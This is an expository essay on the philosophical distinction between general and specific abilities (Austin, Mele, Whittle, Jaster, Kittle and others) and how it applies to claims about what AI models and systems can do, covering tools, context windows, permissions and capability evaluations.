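# General and Specific Abilities, and the Role of Opportunity in Claims About What AI Systems Can Do

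## What it means to say that a person or a model can do something

In the philosophy of action, a general ability is one that someone can have without any present chance to use it. A specific ability is the ability to act here and now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), revised in 2025, illustrates the difference with two tennis players. One is at the service line with a ball and a racquet, and nothing prevents her from serving. The other has had the same training and has served many times before, but she has no racquet or ball and is miles from a court. Both players have the general ability to serve, but only the first has the specific ability, which philosophers also call a particular, all-in or wide ability.

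"Can she serve?" therefore has two defensible answers for the player who is miles away. The conversation usually makes clear which one matters. A coach picking a team for next month would count her as able to serve, while someone who needs a serve in the next minute would not. Claims about artificial intelligence often lack that context. A developer reports that a model can write software, a customer finds that it cannot change a single file, and the two may agree on every fact. It still matters whether the model lacked the competence or the means, for instance to someone deciding whether it is safe to release with more access.

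### Three uses of "can"

In *Ifs and Cans*, a lecture on what it means to say that someone could have acted otherwise, J. L. Austin (1956) distinguished three uses of "can". "He could have read *Emma* but he had no copy" ascribes the ability to read the novel but not the opportunity. "He could have smashed it, only he is no good at the smash", said of a tennis player facing a lob, ascribes the opportunity but not the ability. In the third use, the person has both and, in Austin's words, "really actually fully can here and now". Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, discusses an everyday example of this use: Louise is able to pick Roger up from work at 6pm. Telling Roger this would mislead him if Louise drives well but has no car that evening.

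The opportunity use is the easiest to overlook. Kittle points out that "He is able to apply for a British passport" is true of a British citizen who could never fill in the form correctly. The citizen has something closer to a right than to a skill. Austin conceded in a footnote that "right", "skill" and "capacity" all need sorting out before anyone properly understands "can".

Austin took the *Emma* example from the philosopher P. H. Nowell-Smith, who added that the same man could not have read *Werther*, because he does not know German. Lacking a copy or lacking German would each make it false that he could, in the full sense, have read the book that night. But a trip to a library would fix the first problem, while the second would take years of lessons. On Nowell-Smith's account, the evidence differs too. We show that the man had the ability by pointing to other occasions on which he managed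 similar tasks, often enough to rule out a fluke, and we show that he lacked the opportunity by looking at the facts of that night. Austin accepted this contrast for the sake of argument but doubted that it was so sharp. If a drug prevented the man from reading, we know this only from what drugs have done to other readers.

He was firmer about sentences with an "if". "He could have read *Emma* if there had been a copy" implies that he had the ability to read it but, because there was no copy, could not have read it in the full sense, although it sounds like a slightly cautious way of saying that he could have. Likewise, saying that an AI model could carry out some task if it had access to the internet implies that the model has the ability but cannot carry out the task now. A listener who forgets the condition will wrongly believe that the model can do the task now, and one who concludes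 that the model is incompetent will overlook its ability.

### Ability, disposition and opportunity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an ability as a power that relates an agent (someone or something that acts) to an action. The power to speak French is an ability because speaking is an action, but the power to understand a French sentence is not, because understanding is not typically an action. A disposition is a property such as fragility or solubility. A fragile glass, for example, is disposed to break when struck. An opportunity consists of the circumstances, beyond the agent's own competence, that must hold for the agent to be in a position to act, which for a tennis player include having a racquet, a ball and a court. Philosophers disagree about exactly how general and specific abilities depend on one another.

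Abilities and dispositions persist when nothing is happening. A glass is fragile while it stands whole in a cupboard, and a person sitting still has the ability to raise her arm. Kittle borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who has not golfed for years and is sitting in an office with no room to golf. Mele is able to golf, although he is not able to golf just now. The second claim does not cancel the first, because Mele still differs from a person who never learned the game, and the difference would show if both were on a golf course.

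A person who has the skill to do something may still be unable to do it because they lack the opportunity. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) retells a case from Ann Whittle in which Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair, watches a child drown. Ben still has the ability to swim in one sense, but he is not able to save the child in the sense that matters for blame.

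The encyclopedia uses the word "ability" only for agents, and it is debatable whether a computer program is an agent at all. But ordinary English also uses "able to" for things that are not agents. Kittle collects sentences in which a particle detector is able to detect the Higgs boson and a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture. One can therefore ask what a program is able to do without first deciding whether it has a mind.

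### The parts of an AI system

In Kittle's 2022 paper, a doctor is shocked to hear that a patient with crippled hands can write. The patient's husband explains that the couple bought a special computer with a keyboard so sensitive that she can type by touching the keys with a wand. The doctor was thinking of what she could do with her hands alone, while her husband was thinking of what she could do with the computer. Claims about what an AI can do invite the same confusion, because they may be about the model alone or about the model together with much else, such as tools.

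*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that for today's neural networks, a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture. The architecture is the plan of the network, and the parameters are numbers. The best-known parameters are the weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve performance. An AI system is the model together with whatever it runs with, such as written instructions, an interface, other software and databases.

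The boundary between AI models and AI systems is unsettled. Sun and colleagues collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and many of them blur the distinction. Courts have had to draw it anyway. In the AlienChat case in China, a court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material. It placed the fault with the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the components they had built around the model had elicited the output.

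A language model on its own takes in and produces text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. *From Deliberately Constructed Systemic Representations of the World of Activity to Dialogue* (2026) quotes an OpenAI definition of the context window as the total number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can attend to at once. A document outside the window does not affect the answer unless something copies it in.

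A tool is software outside the model that the model can call, such as a web search or a machine for running code. The model writes a request in a set form, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back into the context window for the model's next step. When a system repeats this loop many times in pursuit of a goal, developers call it an agent, using the word more narrowly than philosophers do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that makes plans, performs multi-step tasks and interacts with its environment, with little or no human oversight. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, describes the loop as gathering context, taking action and verifying the results.

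A permission is an authorisation to use a tool or to change something. Software may enforce it, or it may exist only as a rule in the system's instructions. A system's access may not match its competence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that restricted permissions can limit what a system does, and that broad access with poor oversight can give even a limited model substantial influence.

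The usual word for what an AI system can do is "capability", which is ambiguous in the same way as "can". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks or functions that a system "can perform", and how competently it can perform them. That definition fits both all-in ability and ability alone. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses a narrower notion from psychological measurement, in which a capability is a hidden property of the system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. The level of the capability and the difficulty of the task together predict the result. This notion is much closer to Austin's ability alone. The paper also distinguishes capabilities from propensities, which are a model's systematic tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as flattering the user.

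A capability evaluation tests what a system can and cannot do, usually with a set of tasks and a method of scoring the results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to record the identity conditions and the operational context of whatever they test. The identity conditions are fixed attributes such as the architecture, parameters and version. The operational context covers the tools, settings, hardware and limit on tokens or queries. The framework treats both as part of the description of the thing being evaluated, so it does not settle whether the first corresponds to ability and the second to opportunity.

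Finally, elicitation is the effort to draw out a system's best performance. An evaluator may reword the request, add worked examples or ask for step-by-step reasoning. Results depend heavily on this, so a low score may only reflect poor elicitation. The *International AI Safety Report* concludes that it is particularly hard to be sure that a system lacks a capability.

### One faulty program in five settings

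Suppose a small firm uses a program to add up its invoices, and the total is too low in months with 31 days. Someone at the firm asks a language model to fix the program. Developers have seen the model fix many similar programs, but never this one. The model's weights and the wording of the request stay the same, and only the circumstances change.

| Setting | Has the code? | Can run the code? | May save changes? | Token limit |
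|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ample |
| No-run | Yes | No | Yes | Ample |
| No-code | No, only a description of the fault | No | Yes, but has no file to change | Ample |
| No-save | Yes | Yes, including altered copies | No | Ample |
| Cut-off | Yes | Yes | Yes | A few thousand |

When a model has a good record of fixing programs and everything the job requires, it is natural to say that it can fix the program. Someone could object, pedantically, that the model only produces text, while other software opens the file, runs the program and writes the correction to the disk. On that view, only the system as a whole can fix the program.

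If the model cannot run the code, it can still read it, and competent programmers find many faults by reading. An untested repair can also be correct. But the model can no longer test its work. Suppose that it repairs programs of this sort nine times in ten when it can run them and four times in ten when it cannot. Some people would say that it can still fix the program, but less reliably. Others would say that it can only guess at a fix, and that the firm should not describe the result as a repair.

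The no-code setting looks like the case of the man without a copy of *Emma*. The model cannot repair a program it doesn't have, but it seems unfair to say it lacks the skill because nobody supplied the file. The comparison is imperfect because a man without the novel cannot read any of it, whereas the model might guess from the description that the program stops counting a day early, and tell the firm where to look. It might even write a replacement from scratch. Whether either counts as fixing the program depends on what the firm meant by its request.

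In the no-save setting, the model can find the fault, correct it in a temporary copy and confirm that the totals are right. A person who did all this and then found the file locked would say that she could fix it if the firm let her. The firm's own copy is still faulty, though. The meaning of "cannot save" depends on how the firm withholds permission. If the computer blocks changes to the file, "cannot save" is literally true. But if the firm has only written "do not save any changes" in the instructions, nothing would stop the model from saving, and "cannot" means something like "may not". "Able" can also refer to permission. Kittle notes that a student is "able to take the exam once per year", whatever the student knows.

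In the cut-off setting, the model has everything it needs except enough tokens to finish. Suppose the limit is four thousand tokens, reading the program takes half of them, and the model is cut off after it has traced the fault to one function but before it has written the correction. One could say that the model can fix the program but ran out of time, like a crossword solver called away after a minute. One could equally say that a model which needs more than four thousand tokens cannot do the job in four thousand, and that this is a fact about the model. Success under a higher limit would not necessarily show that the model can fix programs either. With enough tokens, it might succeed by trying one small change after another until the totals came out right, and fewer people would call that an ability to fix programs.

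## Philosophical accounts of general and specific ability

Some of the disagreement about the invoice program comes from uncertainty about what an ability is. Philosophers have proposed several definitions, mostly while arguing about free will, since many of them think people act freely only if they could have acted otherwise. The definitions rarely conflict over ordinary cases, so it helps to test them on a few awkward ones.

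One case is Mele, the golfer sitting in his office. In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) describes Fred, who has trained at handstands and rarely fails at them, but has a broken arm today. In *Dispositional Abilities*, Whittle (2010) describes two more people. Sally sings well but freezes whenever her aunt is present. The other, whom Kittle calls Jay, fails to clear a five-foot bar in almost all circumstances but reliably clears it under one fortuitous set of conditions.

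### Honoré's typist and Mele's golfer

In 1964 the legal philosopher Tony Honoré distinguished "can (general)", which we mostly use for types of action, from "can (particular)", which we mostly use for single actions. A typist who claims that she can type sixty words a minute is using the general "can". She means that she normally succeeds when she tries, not that she once managed it by a fluke. For the particular "can", Honoré gave a blunter test, which Jaster quotes: someone who tried to do something could do it if he succeeded and could not if he failed. By this test, a typist who can generally type sixty words a minute, but one morning tries and manages only fifty, could not type sixty that morning.

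Mele's 2003 definitions depend on opportunity instead. A general practical ability, in his terms, requires neither a present opportunity nor a particular occasion. A specific practical ability is an ability to do something now or on a specified later occasion. Mele in his office may therefore lack the ability to golf now but still have the ability to golf at three o'clock.

Suppose a good golfer stands over a short putt, club in hand, and misses. By Honoré's test, he could not hole it. But he had the skill and the opportunity, so if specific ability is just the combination of the two, he could. Philosophers still disagree about whether failure shows that a specific ability was missing. G. H. von Wright thought it does, while Michael Fara holds that the ability can survive a failed attempt. Philosophers also disagree about whether success proves ability. Austin thought that a golfer who holes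 the putt must have had the ability to do it. Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to do so, because people are able, in this sense, to do whatever they do. But she had no control over the die, so she lacked the intentional ability to roll a six.

### Which kind of ability comes first

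The encyclopedia describes two ways of relating general and specific ability. The more familiar one starts with general ability and treats a specific ability as a general ability plus some further condition, such as an opportunity. Mele, for example, has the general ability to golf, so he needs only a course and a set of clubs to have the specific ability.

Fred's case is harder to describe in this way. He has a clear floor and plenty of time, but he cannot do a handstand today because his arm is broken. The philosopher Anthony Kenny thought that an opportunity is something external, and a broken arm is not external in any ordinary sense. If opportunity includes every condition for acting other than competence, then a healthy arm is part of Fred's opportunity, but few people would put it like that. We could instead say that Fred has lost his general ability until the arm heals, but that makes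 him too much like someone who never learned to do a handstand. Jaster observes that philosophers usually ignore this problem and give a missing racquet and a broken leg as examples of the same thing.

Jay's case raises a different problem. He seems to lack the general ability to jump five feet, yet he can make the jump in the fortuitous circumstances, so his specific ability does not seem to be a general ability plus an opportunity. Pavese (2026), in *Skill*, gives a similar example of a small child who can sink a basket because someone lifts her up to it. Pavese grants the child the specific ability to sink a basket here and now but not the skill.

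In *The Agentive Modalities*, Maier (2013) instead starts from the notion of an option, which he takes from decision theory, the formal study of choice. An agent's options are the acts open to her in her situation. On this approach, an agent has a specific ability when she has an option, and a general ability when she has that option across a suitable range of circumstances. Mele does not have the option of golfing in his office but has it in many other places, so he has the general ability. Jay has an option in the lucky circumstances but no general ability, which seems right. We need not decide whether Fred's arm belongs to him or to his circumstances, because either way a handstand is not an option today.

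The drawback is that Maier treats options as primitive, so he does not define them in terms of anything simpler. We can say that Fred lacks the option, but the account does not tell us what lacking it consists in. Maier also thinks that an agent either has an option or does not. Jaster doubts this. She imagines two equally good pianists, one of whom has drunk too much coffee. The shaky pianist can still play a difficult piece here and now, only less well than the other, so specific abilities also seem to come in degrees. Maier responds that some similar notion may come in degrees, but that "option" does not refer to it.

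Maier's approach also needs some way of choosing the suitable range of circumstances. Mele presumably spends most of his life in offices, beds and other places where golf is not an option, so he would have the option in very few moments picked at random. The suitable range therefore has to be something like the circumstances in which he has clubs and a course.

### Whittle's global and local abilities

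Whittle includes the range of circumstances in the definition. She adapts an account of dispositions by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, on which a thing is disposed to behave in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Each case is a precise type of stimulus in precise circumstances. For a glass's disposition to break when dropped, for example, a drop from a greater height is a different case. For abilities, the stimulus can be internal, such as a decision.

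A global ability requires properties in virtue of which the agent would succeed in a suitable proportion of a wide range of cases. An "all-in" local ability concerns just one type of case, with every relevant variable specified. What Whittle calls fairly local abilities fall in between, with some circumstances held fixed and others allowed to vary. She uses hyphens to show when the circumstances are part of the ability. For example, Sally still has the ability to sing when her aunt is in the room, because she would succeed in most cases, but she lacks the ability to-sing-when-her-aunt-is-present.

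Sally therefore has a global ability without one of the corresponding local abilities, while Jay has a local ability without the global one. Whittle thinks the same is true of objects. A sturdy brick may have a weak spot where a certain kind of blow would shatter it, and a fragile glass may have a strong spot on which it can land without breaking.

Whittle credits Jay with an ability to make the jump only if Jay would succeed reliably whenever the fortuitous circumstances recur. But this requirement rules out fewer flukes as the circumstances are described in more detail. If the laws of nature are deterministic and the description is complete, whatever happened once would happen on every repetition, so any fluke would count as an all-in local ability. We therefore have to let something vary between repetitions to separate abilities from flukes.

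The spectrum does help with the missed putt, since Fara and von Wright may each be right about a different ability. Something "masks" a disposition when it blocks the usual effect but leaves the disposition in place. Fara's example is a piece of wood, which is disposed to burn when heated but will not burn in a vacuum chamber. In Whittle's view, global abilities can be masked but all-in local ones cannot. If a gust of wind carries the ball away from the hole, the golfer keeps his global ability to hole short putts but lacks the all-in local ability to hole this putt in this gust.

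Whittle uses the distinction against Fara in a debate about moral responsibility. In one version of a famous example from Harry Frankfurt, a scientist named Black implants a device in Jones's brain. The device would force Jones to go through with killing the mayor if he wavered, but he never wavers, so it stays idle. Fara says that Jones was still able to do otherwise, because the device would only have masked this ability. Whittle agrees that Jones had the global ability but denies that he had the ability to-do-otherwise-with-the-device-present, which she thinks is the one at issue. Similarly, she says that Ben, the swimmer tied to a chair, has the global ability to swim but not the ability to-swim-when-bound-to-a-chair.

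We can also treat the circumstances as part of the thing that has the ability. Whittle discusses Alexander Bird's example of a uranium pile with a safety mechanism that lowers boron rods into the pile to absorb radiation when it reaches a critical level. We can say that the pile has a disposition to chain-react but not a disposition to chain-react with the rods lowered. Or we can say that the pile has the disposition to chain-react but the larger object, the pile plus the rods, does not. Whittle thinks the choice matters little because we can translate one description into the other. But people often switch between the two without noticing when they describe an AI model and the system around it.

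### Vihvelin's narrow and wide abilities

Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow from wide abilities by what they depend on. A narrow ability depends only on the agent's internal constitution, so two people who are exact internal copies and live under the same laws of nature have the same narrow abilities. A wide ability also depends on the agent's surroundings. If a copy of Mele were standing on a golf course, both would have the narrow ability to golf, but only the copy would have the wide ability.

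In Mele's case, narrow and wide ability match general and specific ability. In Fred's case they do not, because an exact copy of Fred would also have a broken arm and could not do a handstand anywhere. Fred therefore lacks even the narrow ability at the moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vihvelin allows that such a person may still have the general ability, because he has the narrow ability at most other times. Vihvelin therefore needs three terms to describe Fred. Her terms also distinguish Mele, who needs a change in his surroundings, from Fred, who needs his arm to heal, a difference that talk of "ability plus opportunity" tends to hide.

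Other philosophers, among them Bernard Berofsky and Barbara Vetter, have tied general abilities to the agent's internal properties. Jaster objects that some general abilities depend on the rest of the world. A person's ability to baptise depends on social practices, and the ability to recognise a certain building depends on what the building looks like. A copy of a priest in a society without baptism could not baptise anyone. If these are called wide abilities, then some wide abilities last for years and survive great changes in what the person is doing. Jaster thinks the important feature of the properties underlying a general ability is their stability, although they are usually internal as well.

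Pavese nevertheless defines general abilities as intrinsic properties of the agent. She adds that people with a general ability succeed in most of the situations where they try, counting only situations at least as normal as their own. An injured footballer can therefore keep her skill while she cannot use it. Being healthy is at least as normal as being injured, so the situations that count include those in which she is healthy. Pavese treats success in most of these situations as necessary for a general ability, but perhaps not sufficient.

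### Jaster's success view

According to Jaster, an agent has the ability to do something if and only if she does it in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. Jaster separately defines powers that are not powers to act, such as digesting. Her definition of ability depends on many possible situations, whereas an older view, on which someone has an ability when she would succeed if she tried, depends only on the situations most like the actual one.

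The proportion has no value if *I* is zero. Jaster welcomes this result because it means that a person who could not form the intention lacks the ability. Her example is a cult member so brainwashed that she cannot intend to leave. There are no relevant situations in which she intends to leave, so she is unable to leave.

General and specific abilities differ in which situations are relevant, and that depends on which facts we hold fixed. When we ask about Fred's general ability, we hold fixed his muscles and sense of balance but let the state of his arm vary. He then succeeds in most of the situations in which he intends to do a handstand. When we ask about his specific ability, we also hold the broken arm fixed, and he almost always fails. We can likewise hold fixed or vary the facts about Mele's office and Sally's aunt, without deciding whether any of these facts is internal or external.

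Jaster thinks that we can legitimately hold different amounts of the present situation fixed, and she describes three kinds of specific ability.

- A *particular ability* holds every fact fixed, including the agent's state of mind. Assuming determinism, only the actual situation is left, so the agent has the ability if she intends to act and succeeds, and otherwise lacks it. This is Honoré's test.
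- A *conative ability* holds everything fixed except the agent's motivation. We usually mean this kind when we say that a vegetarian could have eaten the meat but did not want to.
- An *opportunity* holds fixed only the external facts. Jaster admits that it is unclear which facts count as external, and how many of them to include. Perhaps a golfer has an opportunity to hole a putt although a bump that he has not noticed will send the ball off course, and perhaps he does not.

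None of these requires a general ability. Suppose a child is holding a firecracker and an unusually easy-to-use lighter, but has no intention of lighting the firecracker. She could not work most lighters. On Jaster's view, she has the conative ability to light the firecracker, but not the general ability to light firecrackers. Philosophers who want specific abilities to include general ones can define them that way, and Jaster calls such combinations "solid". So whether Jay is a counterexample to "general ability plus opportunity" depends partly on which notion of specific ability we are defining.

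Jaster agrees with Maier that a general ability is made up of abilities in particular situations, but she says more about what those are. To have a particular ability is to intend to act and to succeed. The shaky pianist is not a problem for her either, because she grades abilities by both how reliably the agent succeeds and how good the performance is. We judge archers almost entirely by their reliability, but when someone plays a difficult piano piece, we care mostly about the quality of the performance.

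### Kittle's two kinds of generality

Kittle argues that philosophers have called abilities "general" for two unrelated reasons. An ability may be general because someone can have it without an opportunity to use it, or because it covers a wide range of circumstances. To distinguish abilities that cover a wide range from those that cover a narrow one, Kittle uses "generic" and "specific". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "global" and "local", which avoids confusion with the specific abilities that require an opportunity.

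In his main example, four people can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards by imagining a building, or "memory palace", and placing the cards inside. Marvin can do this only while listening to his favourite song, "Philosophy by Numbers" by Orbital. Mary needs heavy metal, but any heavy metal will do. Marty needs classical music, and Margot can use any music at all. None of them can do it in silence or while listening to several kinds of music at once.

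Suppose no music is playing. None of the four then has an opportunity to memorise the cards, but their abilities still differ, and Margot's covers many more circumstances than Marvin's. Opportunity cannot explain this difference, since all four lack it. Kittle concludes that the difference is between general abilities.

Judging every ability in normal circumstances is difficult because it is not always clear what those are. For memorising a pack of cards, the best candidate is near silence, since official memory competitions usually take place in it, but by that standard none of the four has the ability. Even when the normal circumstances are obvious, we sometimes care about others. People who say they can play tennis do not mean that they can play in a sandstorm, but if sandstorm tennis became a popular sport, that might be the only tennis ability anyone asked about.

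To identify an ability, we must therefore specify both an action and the circumstances in which we assess the person's success at it. Kittle calls these the ability's definitional circumstances, though "assessment circumstances" is a plainer name. They can be entirely hypothetical. To find out whether Marvin has his ability, we suppose that the song is playing and ask how often he would succeed. Whether he has the ability does not depend on whether the song is playing now, although he cannot use it until someone puts the song on.

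Everyday abilities also have assessment circumstances, but we seldom notice them. Kittle borrows an example from the sociologist Harry Collins, who points out that cycling at a busy junction involves making the right sort of eye contact with drivers. If these cues differ between cultures, the ability we call "riding a bike" may differ too.

#### Dina, Dan and the anaesthetised champion

Kittle considers two objections. Suppose Dina can drive on narrow, icy roads in high winds. It seems to follow that she can drive on narrow, icy roads, that she can drive on narrow roads, and that she can drive. One objection is that a single driving ability could make all four statements true.

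Kittle replies with the case of Dan, a nervous and uncoordinated learner. Dan can drive on wide, straight roads in good weather with no traffic, but it does not follow that he can drive in traffic or on other roads. Dina's case is misleading because each added condition makes driving harder, so if she can drive under the hardest conditions, she can also drive under the easier ones. For Dan, each added condition makes driving easier. His ability can still matter, though it may sound contrived. Suppose Jacob needs help moving heavy boxes down a wide, straight road on a Sunday, when there will be no traffic and the forecast is good. Dan can help him, but Mieko, who has never sat in a car, cannot.

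The other objection is that abilities will multiply absurdly. If we may choose any assessment circumstances, then a mediocre tennis player has the ability to beat a multiple grand slam champion who is anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill. Kittle accepts this, but denies that the mediocre player therefore has the ability to beat a champion, because that is a different ability with different assessment circumstances. The stranger ability could also be useful to someone. Kittle imagines a kidnapper who has never played tennis, but wants to see a champion lose and is prepared to drug her. He needs to find someone who could beat her in that state. A mediocre player has that ability and the kidnapper lacks it, even before he has kidnapped anyone.

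Kittle treats abilities as what philosophers call abundant properties, which are so plentiful that almost any description picks one out. He doesn't think each ability needs its own mechanism in the brain or body. The same muscles and training may underlie hundreds of them.

This seems a good reply to the charge of absurdity. But if the assessment circumstances can be anything, almost everyone has some ability to do almost anything, and we learn very little from the bare statement that a person "can beat a champion" unless the speaker or the context makes clear which circumstances are meant.

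Kittle also thinks that Whittle conflates the two kinds of generality. Whittle presents all-in local abilities as the abilities that people have in their actual situation. But by her own definition, whether Sally has the ability to-sing-when-her-aunt-is-present depends on what would happen if her aunt were there, not on whether her aunt is there now. Describing the circumstances more finely does not settle whether they are actual, so Whittle's local abilities are all general in the sense that does not require an opportunity.

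### The agent, the action and the circumstances

We can state the result more exactly by combining Kittle's assessment circumstances with Jaster's way of counting. Let *S* be an agent, *A* an action and *D* a set of assessment circumstances.

- *S* has the **general ability** to *A* in *D* if, holding fixed the features of *S* that underlie the ability, *S* does *A* in a suitable proportion of the circumstances in *D* in which *S* tries to.
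- *S* has an **opportunity** to exercise this ability if *S*'s actual circumstances belong to *D*.
- *S* has the **specific ability** to *A* in *D* if *S* has both the general ability and the opportunity.
- The ability to *A* in *D* is more **local** than the ability to *A* in *E*, and the latter is more **global**, if *D* is a proper subset of *E*.

The memorisers show why an ability can be general and local at once.

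| | Global: wide range of assessment circumstances | Local: narrow range |
|---|---|---|
| **General: no opportunity needed** | Margot, who can use any music, in a silent room | Marvin, who can use only one song, in a silent room |
| **Specific: opportunity needed** | Margot with some music playing | Marvin with his song playing |

Having an ability across a wide range of situations does not guarantee having it in a narrower part of that range, or the reverse. Suppose that there are 100 equally important driving situations and that a person must succeed in 80% of them to count as able to drive. Ten of them involve wide, straight, empty roads in good weather. Dan succeeds in nine of these ten but only 18 of the other 90, for a total of 27 out of 100, so he has the local ability to drive on such roads but lacks the global ability to drive. Sally might succeed at singing in 95 situations out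 of 100 and fail in the five that include her aunt. She would then have the global ability to sing but lack the local ability to sing in front of her aunt.

The one inference Kittle does accept is that someone with an ability across a range of circumstances must also have some more local ability, because we can always narrow the range to circumstances in which she succeeds. But we cannot pick the narrower range in advance and assume she has the ability there.

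Kittle acknowledges two difficulties with the phrase "a suitable proportion". The first is that the threshold varies between abilities. We expect someone who can walk to succeed nearly every time, but we are much more lenient about hitting a bull's eye. The second, harder difficulty is that there seem to be infinitely many possible circumstances, and it is not obvious what it means to succeed in 80% of them. Kittle mentions suggestions by Manley and Wasserman but does not claim to have solved the problem.

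A high success rate also does not amount to skill. Kittle points out that someone might reliably change a tyre because he keeps trying and succeeds on the second or third attempt, without being skilled at it. Pavese makes a similar point with Susie, who believes that she annoys John by smoking, when he is actually annoyed because she has something on her lips. Susie succeeds whenever she tries, so she has the ability to annoy John, but she does so neither intentionally nor skilfully.

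Even when a sentence mentions the circumstances, their role can be unclear. Jaster finds three readings of "Fred can run a marathon in hot weather". It may mean that Fred would have the ability to run a marathon if the weather were hot, which does not imply that he has it now. It may mean that he can perform a special kind of action, running-a-marathon-in-hot-weather, in which case the heat is part of what he sets out to do. Or it may mean that he usually succeeds in situations where the weather is hot and he intends to run a marathon. The last reading is closest to Kittle's assessment circumstances.

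### One distinction or several

These philosophers all agree that people keep abilities they are not using, as Aristotle held against the Megarians. They also agree that Mele can golf in one sense and not in another, and that a general ability involves more than a single lucky success. They disagree about whether a specific ability requires a general one, and about what a single failure shows. Some of this disagreement is about words. For example, Honoré's particular "can" and Mele's specific practical ability are different notions, and a golfer who misses an easy putt may have one without the other.

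The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether there are several distinctions between general and specific ability or only one, which some philosophers have described correctly. The test cases suggest that there are several. Marvin's ability is narrow in range whether or not his song is playing, so range is separate from opportunity. Fred keeps his general ability while lacking the narrow one, so Vihvelin's distinction differs from both.

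Jaster comes closest to a single account, since she explains both general and specific ability by what we hold fixed, but she still needs to distinguish facts we hold fixed from suppositions we add. She compares a runner in Sumatra with a runner at the North Pole and asks whether each can run a marathon in hot weather. For both, we consider only situations with hot weather. The heat is a fact about the surroundings of the runner in Sumatra, while for the runner at the North Pole we only suppose it. Jaster therefore uses different terms for the two abilities. If both runners would succeed equally often, they have the same general ability in the semi-formal sense above, but only the runner in Sumatra has the weather she needs to use it.

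The dispute over which kind of ability is more basic is harder to settle with examples. Jay looked like a counterexample to the view that specific ability is general ability plus opportunity, because he cannot jump five feet in most circumstances. But if we allow local general abilities, he has one, and he has the opportunity to use it whenever the fortuitous circumstances arise. Maier would say that the jump is then one of Jay's options. The two approaches therefore agree about what Jay can do and differ only over which notion explains the other.

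## Tools, context and permissions: part of the ability or part of the opportunity?

The definitions of general and specific ability hold fixed the features of an agent that underlie an ability, and let the circumstances vary. To apply them, we have to decide what belongs to the agent and what belongs to the circumstances. This is easy for a tennis player without a racquet, who lacks only an opportunity, and for a reader without German, who lacks the competence. It is harder to decide which of these a language model resembles when it has no means of running code, has not seen a document or is not permitted to save a file.

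### Three tests for a missing condition

One test, which resembles Vihvelin's idea of a narrow ability, is whether the condition is intrinsic to the agent. Fred's arm passes this test, but Mele's golf course doesn't, because it is part of his circumstances. Kittle agrees that general abilities intuitively depend on intrinsic properties, but warns that this is "not a straightforward matter".

Another test is whether supplying the condition would change the agent. Tennis lessons change a person, but handing her a racquet does not. We could also ask whether the condition is part of the normal circumstances of the action. People normally play tennis with racquets, so someone without one lacks something the action presupposes.

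All three tests sensibly imply that a long-sighted man who has left his reading glasses at home lacks only an opportunity to read, because the glasses are outside him, do not change his eyes, and are ordinary equipment for reading. But if a surgeon corrected his eyes instead, the correction would be intrinsic and the operation would have changed him. The first two tests would then imply that he had lacked the competence to read, although he could read all along.

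The tests work less well on other cases. The table adds the patient who writes with a wand and a special keyboard, a student who would pass a test on French verbs only with a crib sheet, and the man who cannot read *Werther*.

| What the person lacks | Outside the agent? | Would supplying it leave the agent unchanged? | Normal for the action? | Is competence missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A racquet, for tennis | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
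| Glasses, for reading | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The wand and keyboard, for writing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A crib sheet, for the verb test | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A healthy arm, for a handstand | No | No | Yes | No |
| German, for *Werther* | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The last column gives what I take to be the ordinary verdict, though some people would dispute the one about Fred's arm.

The three tests give the same answers for the patient as for the student, even though the correct verdicts are opposite. The same is true of Fred and the man without German, so no combination of the tests can give the right verdict in all six cases. We could fix the second test by asking whether the condition leaves the agent's *competence* unchanged, since a healed arm would not make Fred any more skilled. But to apply that test, we would already need to know what belongs to his competence.

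The patient's missing computer and the student's missing crib sheet would contribute different things. The computer turns touches on keys into letters, but the patient chooses the words, and her doctor wanted to know whether she could communicate in writing. The crib sheet supplies the verb forms, which are what the student's test is about. If the computer proposed whole sentences and the patient only accepted them, we would be much less willing to say that she could write them.

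This suggests a better test: a missing condition is a matter of opportunity if it would not itself supply what the claim credits to the agent. Applying the test takes judgment, because the same condition can be part of the opportunity for one claim and part of the ability for another. The keyboard is part of the opportunity if "she can write" means that she can compose sentences, but typing on it doesn't show that she can write by hand. Fred's arm is part of his circumstances if the claim is about a trained skill, and part of what we are assessing if the claim is about his fitness.

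### If everything counts as opportunity, or nothing does

If we treat every missing condition as a lack of opportunity, anything can do anything. For example, a beginner can beat a chess grandmaster, given an earpiece and a chess program. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves a result of this kind for the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A single transformer of finite size can compute every computable function (any function that some step-by-step procedure can calculate), given the right prompt for each one.

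This proves only that such a network exists, and does not show that any particular commercial model is one. But if we had such a network and counted the prompt as mere opportunity, we would have to say that the network has the ability to do every calculation that any computer can do. That would tell us almost nothing about the network, because the network stays the same for every function and the prompt has to supply everything specific to each one.

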